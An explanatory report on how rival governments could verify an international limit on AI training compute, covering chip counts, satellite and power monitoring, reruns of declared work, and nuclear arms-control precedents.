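Nvidia and Google design AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. It prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each is about the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML's engineers, so a secret factory could hardly acquire one unnoticed. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

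Inspectors can therefore compare several independent counts. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the memory makers' records show 5.5 million stacks delivered for H100s, while the register lists one million of the chips. Those chips account for 5 million stacks. The other 500,000, enough for 100,000 more chips, would need explaining. Some will have gone into faulty units or spares, but a large shortfall in the register would escape notice only if the records of several companies in several countries were wrong in the same way.

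The comparison is less convincing where one government has authority over the whole chain. China cannot buy EUV machines, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. To count those chips, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Beijing could object that the other records come from companies in the United States and places friendly to it, so each side would probably want its own inspectors at the factories.

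Barnett does not expect a simpler way of making chips to spread out the supply chain soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If that is right, counting new chips should stay manageable for years.

### How many AI chips exist, and who owns them?

*How to Catch a GPU* uses the most detailed public estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It says that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, the paper attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

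The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips may be quite different. In April, Epoch AI estimated that Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. It also estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million. The difference matters to an inspector because a register has to match individual chips, and one new chip can equal several H100s.

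These figures are estimates rather than on-site counts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, they are based on company disclosures, reported sales, spending and the work of industry analysts. The estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

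Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so inspectors with access to their records could account for most of it. But a violator would need only a tiny share. An inventory that covered 99.9% of the estimated stock would be very hard to achieve and could still miss about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which at a realistic speed could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks.

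### What satellites can see

An ownership record may also omit the chips' location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods of detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs by the access each method needs. Satellites are one of the national technical means, which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while inspectors need that country's approval to visit a site.

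AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how analysts tell such a site from a warehouse or a factory. They look for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They also use the cooling units to estimate how much computing the building can hold.

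At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI then subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers, and divides that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

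Most estimates are rougher than this one. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once applied its cooling-tower model to a different type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 40% matters little for identifying large sites, but it makes chip counts unreliable, since it could hide tens of thousands of chips at a site with 100,000.

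Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in 2024 that satellite images could reveal the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), concedes that satellites cannot see chips indoors. But its case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, found that companies' announcements did not always match the activity visible from above. Satellite images are therefore a good way to check declarations, even when they cannot replace them.

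Epoch AI's database now covers 96 AI data centres, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, draws 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and *How to Catch a GPU* still uses that number.

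A small research group roughly tripled its coverage in about a year using commercial satellite images and mostly public documents. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts. However, most of the sites in the database are American, and many American local governments post building and air-quality permits online. Foreign analysts looking for sites in China would probably have fewer public documents to start from than Chinese analysts looking for sites in Texas.

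### Why small sites are much harder

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, a figure it takes from Clymer (2025). Satellites might miss sites below this size, and the search becomes intractable as sites get smaller still. The chip count is approximate, since 10 megawatts would run between 8,000 and 12,000 H100-equivalents at the power use of two of the largest sites in Epoch AI's database. More efficient chips will raise that number.

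Ten megawatts looks optimistic as a detection threshold for a search that starts without a tip. The FAS study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack the recognisable layout. Epoch AI warns that its search could miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. An analyst with a picture of the right street may well recognise a 10-megawatt site, but finding that street in a large country is harder. At the lowest price FAS gives for commercial images, about $15 per square kilometre, covering all of China once would cost some $144 million. The most expensive images cost several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

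A government would first search the pictures with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell data centres from other buildings. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centres. A classifier that recognises 90% of data centres and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would find nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 other buildings. Analysts could work through that list. If the search also had to cover 10 million smaller buildings, the same error rate would add about 100,000 false alarms.

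These figures are invented, but they show why an error rate that sounds low can be far too high when applied to a whole country. Low error rates are also hard to measure with a small test. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 pictures of ordinary buildings could still misclassify as many as 3% of such pictures in general use.

Infrared images could also help to find data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests them because a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day while its chips run and its coolers remove the heat. The satellite company SatVu has published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine that, by the company's account, shows which parts of the site are active (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026). But bitcoin mines are also full of hot chips, and the 2025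 paper considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, so someone would still have to go inside to check.

### Electricity records, suppliers and whistleblowers

A site that draws 10 megawatts around the clock uses about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. The local power company will know about it, but it will not stand out in national statistics because many factories use as much. A thousand-megawatt site stands out more because it needs new power lines or its own power station. For sites of either size, a foreign government would normally need the suspected country's cooperation to see the detailed records, which are held there.

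Suppliers are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that the companies selling them keep documents. It treats satellite images, news reports and social media posts as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A delivery record or a building worker's photograph can narrow the search from a country to an address, and a satellite can then observe even a small site.

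People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. If each of 200 people has an independent 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government or a journalist, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. The 1% is a guess, and colleagues who share the same loyalties and fears are not really independent, but the calculation suggests that whistleblowers, like satellites, are much more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Barnett adds that few researchers can currently make meaningful advances at the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme.

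Deliberate hiding would widen the uncertainty in all of these estimates.

### How much training could a 10-megawatt site do?

Imagine a site with 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what satellites are said to detect reliably. Suppose that in training they reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together they perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table gives the times for other training totals and for sites one-tenth and ten times the size.

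| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s (about 1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (about 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because it doubles the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

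Satellites would greatly help in policing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because a violator would need a building that takes months or years to put up. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show the land clearing and the new buildings, so other governments could ask questions before training started instead of discovering a completed run.

A thousand H100s, drawing about one megawatt, could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed ban within a month. A site that size is far too small for satellites to detect reliably. The kind of agreement Barnett describes would therefore move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from production onwards, rather than rely on satellites to find violators. Its success would depend on how good the initial inventory of chips was.

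### Better algorithms shrink the target

The times above are for a fixed number of operations, but better methods keep reducing the number needed to reach a given capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although it probably took less compute to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. To isolate the effect of compute, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, within which the training method stayed the same while the compute varied. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points to the score. At a fixed amount of compute, better methods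 added 0.297 points a year at the frontier. One year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The uncertainty is very large. The values for the effect of compute differ considerably among the three LLaMA families, and the resulting estimates run from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier study with a range of two to six, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. The next table applies some of these rates to the run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 10,000 H100s 290 days.

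| Yearly fall in compute needed | Same capability, one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 days | 290 days |
| Threefold | 97 days | 32 days |
| Sixfold | 48 days | 8 days |
| Fiftyfold | 6 days | 3 hours |

This limits how long satellites will be useful. Running for a year, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, well beyond what they can do. With a sixfold yearly gain, it comes within their reach after about 14 months, and with a threefold gain, after just under two years. To go on preventing it, the parties would have to keep lowering the training limit and looking for smaller sites. Barnett writes that if the trend continued far enough, a single consumer graphics card might suffice, and control through compute would probably become infeasible.

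A secret project may improve more slowly than the table suggests. The past gains came from an industry with vast numbers of chips for experiments, and a hidden group would have fewer chips and people. An agreement could also restrict the research that produces such gains. But a hidden group would start with everything other researchers had already published, and AI systems now do some of the research.

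The newest evidence weakens the case for relying on satellites. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In the worked example, a site at the edge of detection performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days, so it could have trained any one of these models in less time than that if its engineers had the expertise.

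The main dispute is whether they would have known how. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a group without its methods would presumably need more compute and a bigger site. Developers also need chips for the experiments that precede the final training run. The strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies can say with confidence.

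McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in national regulation can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. A lower threshold adds little burden when a company reports its own training runs to its own government. But under a treaty between rivals, a party with 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed the lower threshold in 29 days, compared with 290 days for 10²⁶.

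## Can inspectors tell what the chips are used for?

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says they are used only for inference, to answer customers' questions. Inspectors confirm the count. The site could still complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and inspectors walking between the racks would not notice, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic.

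Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way round this called compute accounting. The operator shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. At 40% of the H100's rated speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the operator must account for more than 99% of them to rule out one such run. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 92% is enough.

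### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can match serial numbers against a register, watch the gates and install cameras over the racks. The cameras would show somebody removing a chip or plugging in a new cable, but not what the chips compute.

Inspectors could read the code to find out what the chips are used for. This needs little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often make up for missing technology. But a government may guard its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, and inspectors cannot easily be sure that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, and four also call for measuring devices outside the chips.

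Cutting the power is the inspectors' last resort. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that monitored sites will stay controllable even if dangerous training runs get smaller, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. A shutdown would stop customer services as well as training, so a government would be unlikely to agree to one on mere suspicion.

### What power readings reveal

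A chip's electricity use rises and falls with its work, and a sensor on the supply cable can record this without relying on the operator's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether such a sensor can expose hidden training. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned the patterns of the permitted work (idling and inference) and raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling them. In the test recordings, it detected all 188 usable episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

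That is a very good result for one chip. But at the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip site would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips, which might work because a large training run has to use many chips at once.

A dishonest operator could also spoil the recording of permitted work, which has to come from the operator's own chips. Kimpson's program used 340 five-second windows of this recording, about 28 minutes, to set its alarm level. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training made it miss one kind of hidden training completely. The fault caused no false alarms that might have revealed it, and inspectors could not find it by testing the program on ordinary training, which it still detected. They would need to know exactly what the chips were running during the recording. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the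 disguise to beat the detector.

Two other studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, instead taught their programs with labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that the programs were 97% and 98% accurate. When a light form of training was disguised by mixing it with other work, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98% by adding a second test that looks for each update of the weights.

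Inspectors might also want to know how much hidden computing could fit under a given electricity reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the total energy:

energy = (declared operations × their energy cost) + (hidden operations × their energy cost) + overhead.

The meter shows only total energy use. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared job of 100 operations could legitimately use from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation. Inspectors must then accept any reading up to 140 units. An operator who runs the job at 1.0 can use the remaining 40 units for hidden operations. If each of those uses 0.5 units, the operator can run 80 of them, provided the chips have time to spare.

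On Nvidia A100 chips, energy readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is a worst case, but a schedule designed to make the readings look innocent still hid at least 0.41. Under the study's strictest extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. If that figure also held for 10,000 H100s, up to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations a year could stay hidden. That is 19 times the threshold for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far too much, but only about 2% of a run at 10²⁷ FLOP.

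### Network limits and network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips that run a model for customers send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

Suppose a pod sends out 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at 200 bytes each including formatting, so it needs a link of 20 megabytes a second. A full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes. Sending that set once over the link would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, and a training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

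Inspectors could enforce the limit with existing network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. The limit would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers learned to train with fewer or smaller exchanges. Compressing the corrections a hundredfold would cut the three hours to 100 seconds. A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% of rated speed, 128 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so with pods of this size the limit would not be enough to enforce the strictest proposed ban.

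*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that uses network taps to copy the traffic on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if even one character of the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask for the data behind a hash, the operator cannot pass off an altered version as the original, because its hash would be different. The device also rewrites details such as the timing of packets, in which an operator could hide messages.

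This is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of a secret job out of the building through the cables, though it does not stop anyone from running the job inside. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

### Security features on the chip

A chip could also help verify its own location. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within five milliseconds of the question being sent comes from at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

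According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced American-made AI chips to prevent smuggling. The article also describes offline licensing, under which a chip needs a licence to operate. An international regulator could renew the licence only while the owner followed the rules.

Engineers could add such functions to existing chips by putting a small secure processor next to each one, in a box that destroys the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count operations, save the contents of the chip's memory or decide which other chips it may talk to. In a treaty between rivals, however, both sides must believe nobody has sabotaged the processor, which is difficult. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes instead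 that each side use computers it trusts and that the two compare results. A draft of the proposal on LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, explains that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

### Saved records and reruns

If inspectors cannot fully trust a chip's own report, they can repeat some of the chip's computations. The idea comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

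In Shavit's protocol, software built into each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights in its memory. The operator separately keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings, the starting point of the random-number generator and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later select some chips at random and read their logs. For each hash, the operator has to show a declared run that would have put those weights on that chip. A hash that fits no declared run is evidence of hidden training. To check a declared run, inspectors take one saved copy of the weights, repeat the short stretch of training that follows and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, they accept that the declared training took place. Because they repeat only short stretches, they need far less compute than the original run.

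Suppose that a fraction f of all work segments carries a false declaration and that inspectors check n of them at random. One check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so all n checks miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Falsely declared share | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
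| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, inspectors need to make about 3/f checks, where f is the share of segments that are falsely declared. If that share is 1%, about 300 checks are enough whether there are a million segments or a billion. But a treaty would ban runs of a certain size, and the same run is a smaller share of a bigger fleet's work, so bigger fleets need more checks. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps about 9,600 H100s busy for a month. In a fleet of one million, that is just under 1% of the month's work, and inspectors would probably find it with 310 checks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 3,100. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes, the number also grows as chips get faster and training methods improve. Even so, a few thousand checks a month look far more manageable than searching a country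 for ever smaller buildings.

The formula assumes that inspectors draw at random from all the work, that the operator cannot change a record after learning it was chosen, and that checking a false segment always exposes it. If reruns expose only half of the false segments they examine, inspectors need twice as many checks. Inspectors cannot draw work from a chip that is missing from the register, however many checks they make.

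A successful rerun also does not prove that the chip did nothing else. Developers often make chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might use this gap to hide other work.

Hardware faults could also lead to false accusations. If a fault causes one honest segment in 1,000 to fail to match, 3,000 checks a month would produce about three false accusations, and a real cheat could blame the hardware too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that governments agree beforehand on how to escalate an investigation until it establishes either a technical error or bad intent. It also explains that, to get exact matches, the operator has to record details such as how many requests a chip processed together. These details can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers, and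 because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can slightly change the result.

Newer designs combine reruns with the network taps described above, which give inspectors hashes that do not come from the operator's chips. They also make the rerun harder to fake. In Cankaya's design, a fast computer that nobody fully trusts reruns the calculation from its inputs without seeing the operator's claimed answer, so it cannot just copy it. A simpler, trusted device then compares the two answers.

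### Can a country prove its compliance without giving away secrets?

A rerun needs the weights, the training data and the code, which are what a company or an army most wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. One of its schemes would put simple, single-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres and carry out the sensitive reruns in a separate, shared data centre that both sides have checked. The shared centre would report little more than whether the declaration was true.

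Cankaya would keep the data inside the operator's facility. Each side would bring its own computers for the rerun, and an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors' machines send out. A one-word verdict leaves little room to smuggle out model weights. The operator would still have to trust its own engineers to block every other route out, including radio signals and power cables.

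Lawfare published a more optimistic view, that confidential computing, a commercial technology that lets a chip process data its users cannot read, is probably enough to get started. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach that the article says could be applied at scale today. That may well be true when a company wants to convince a friendly regulator. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state with physical access to them, and a treaty between the United States and China would have to deal with such a state.

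Military use is even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain only partly verifiable even after five years of serious work. Armies might also refuse taps and reruns in their data centres. If the treaty exempted those sites, a government could move the forbidden training there.

### Reinforcement learning, scattered sites and small experiments

Most of these checks are designed for the long first stage of training, but post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so for long stretches the chips do the kind of work that an agreement would permit. The training in Kimpson's experiment was ordinary fine-tuning, and it is unclear how well the experiment's detection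 method would work on reinforcement learning.

Network limits also help less here, because pods can send their attempts as text over a slow link and receive new weights every few hours. An operator could also declare the attempts to be answers for customers. A rerun would correctly confirm that the model had produced the text, but inspectors would still have to find out where it went. The MIRI draft's ban on large post-training runs would therefore be harder to check than its ban on training a new model from scratch.

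A developer might also spread a run over many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this would reduce efficiency only slightly, so they want verification to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a larger run. Unexplained chip-hours also add up across sites. If a country has 100 data centres with 10,000 H100s each, and each leaves 1% of its chip-hours unexplained, the total is 87.6 million chip-hours a year. That is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have to limit the national total of unexplained hours as well as the percentage at each site.

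The limits on research that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote into the MIRI draft would be even harder to check. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP takes one H100 about a month, or sixteen of them about two days. Inspectors would need to check nearly every chip in a fleet of one million every month to have a 95% chance of finding it. Some research, such as working out an idea on a whiteboard, uses no chips. For checking research, interviews and whistleblowers are likely to matter more than measurements. Of the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, three rely on people, one on the chips and two on equipment outside them.

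### What is ready, and what engineers are testing

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long different methods would take to develop.

| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under 1 year |
| Limiting network speed between pods | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitoring what enters and leaves a site | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power use with recordings of approved work | Under 2 years |
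| Locating chips by timed signals | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors in or beside AI chips | 2–5 years |

An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on people, cameras and network limits, which require a lot of access or interfere with ordinary business. The methods that protect secrets better take longer to develop. Harack and colleagues similarly judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also finds that states could eventually check compliance. If the sixfold yearly efficiency gain estimated earlier continued for five years, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 1.3 × 10²³, which a pod of 128 H100s could perform in a month.

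Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, uses past cooperation between the two countries to examine how far they could cooperate on verification. Neither government has committed to any of the methods in the table.

Two companies are trying to move the technology out of the laboratory. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on one rack of H200s, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article also says the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The article reports no results from either project.

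Lucid's project has the more convincing design because the people looking for weaknesses do not work for the company. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the government-funded institute that hosts the cluster decides how to attack the system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will include failures. The cluster also runs the institute's normal work, so the tests should show how often honest use sets off an alarm. Kimpson's successful test, by comparison, used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

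## Have rival powers kept their arms-control agreements?

Engineers can test whether a verification method works, but history is a better guide to whether rival governments would let each other use it and then keep their agreement. The closest precedents are US agreements with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, on weapons that both sides considered vital to their survival. Some held for decades, but Moscow secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale and, according to the United States, also broke a missile treaty.

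### The dispute over test-ban inspections

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed the three governments into talks on a ban. In the summer of 1958 their experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States insisted that inspectors visit some of the doubtful sites.

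All three countries stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. They had not agreed on any inspections, yet the moratorium lasted nearly three years. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists uncertainty about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the strains on the talks.

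Meanwhile, the negotiators haggled over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate in each country every year. The figures below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
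| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

The Americans arrived at 20 inspections a year by proposing to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 31%, and three visits 14%. Inspectors could improve these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, such as those in places that rarely have earthquakes. Even so, the seven visits Washington last demanded could easily have missed a small programme. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, points out that both governments based their numbers on political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not on seismologists' advice.

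The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the inspection plan a way to bring in spies. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to worry, because President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on their way to a site, but such safeguards could not hide everything they might see there.

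The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, and left out underground tests. It required no inspections. Apart from underground tests that leaked radioactive debris across borders, both superpowers kept to it, and it is still in force. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine. In 1996 diplomats completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force.

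### The INF Treaty: 2,692 missiles and one disputed one

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and not to build new ones. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

Satellites could not reliably track these missiles, which were small and travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

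The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and could permanently post up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, also made missiles that the treaty allowed. The Americans therefore devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

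These arrangements worked. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records about 450 American inspections at former Soviet sites by mid-1994, in addition to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided.

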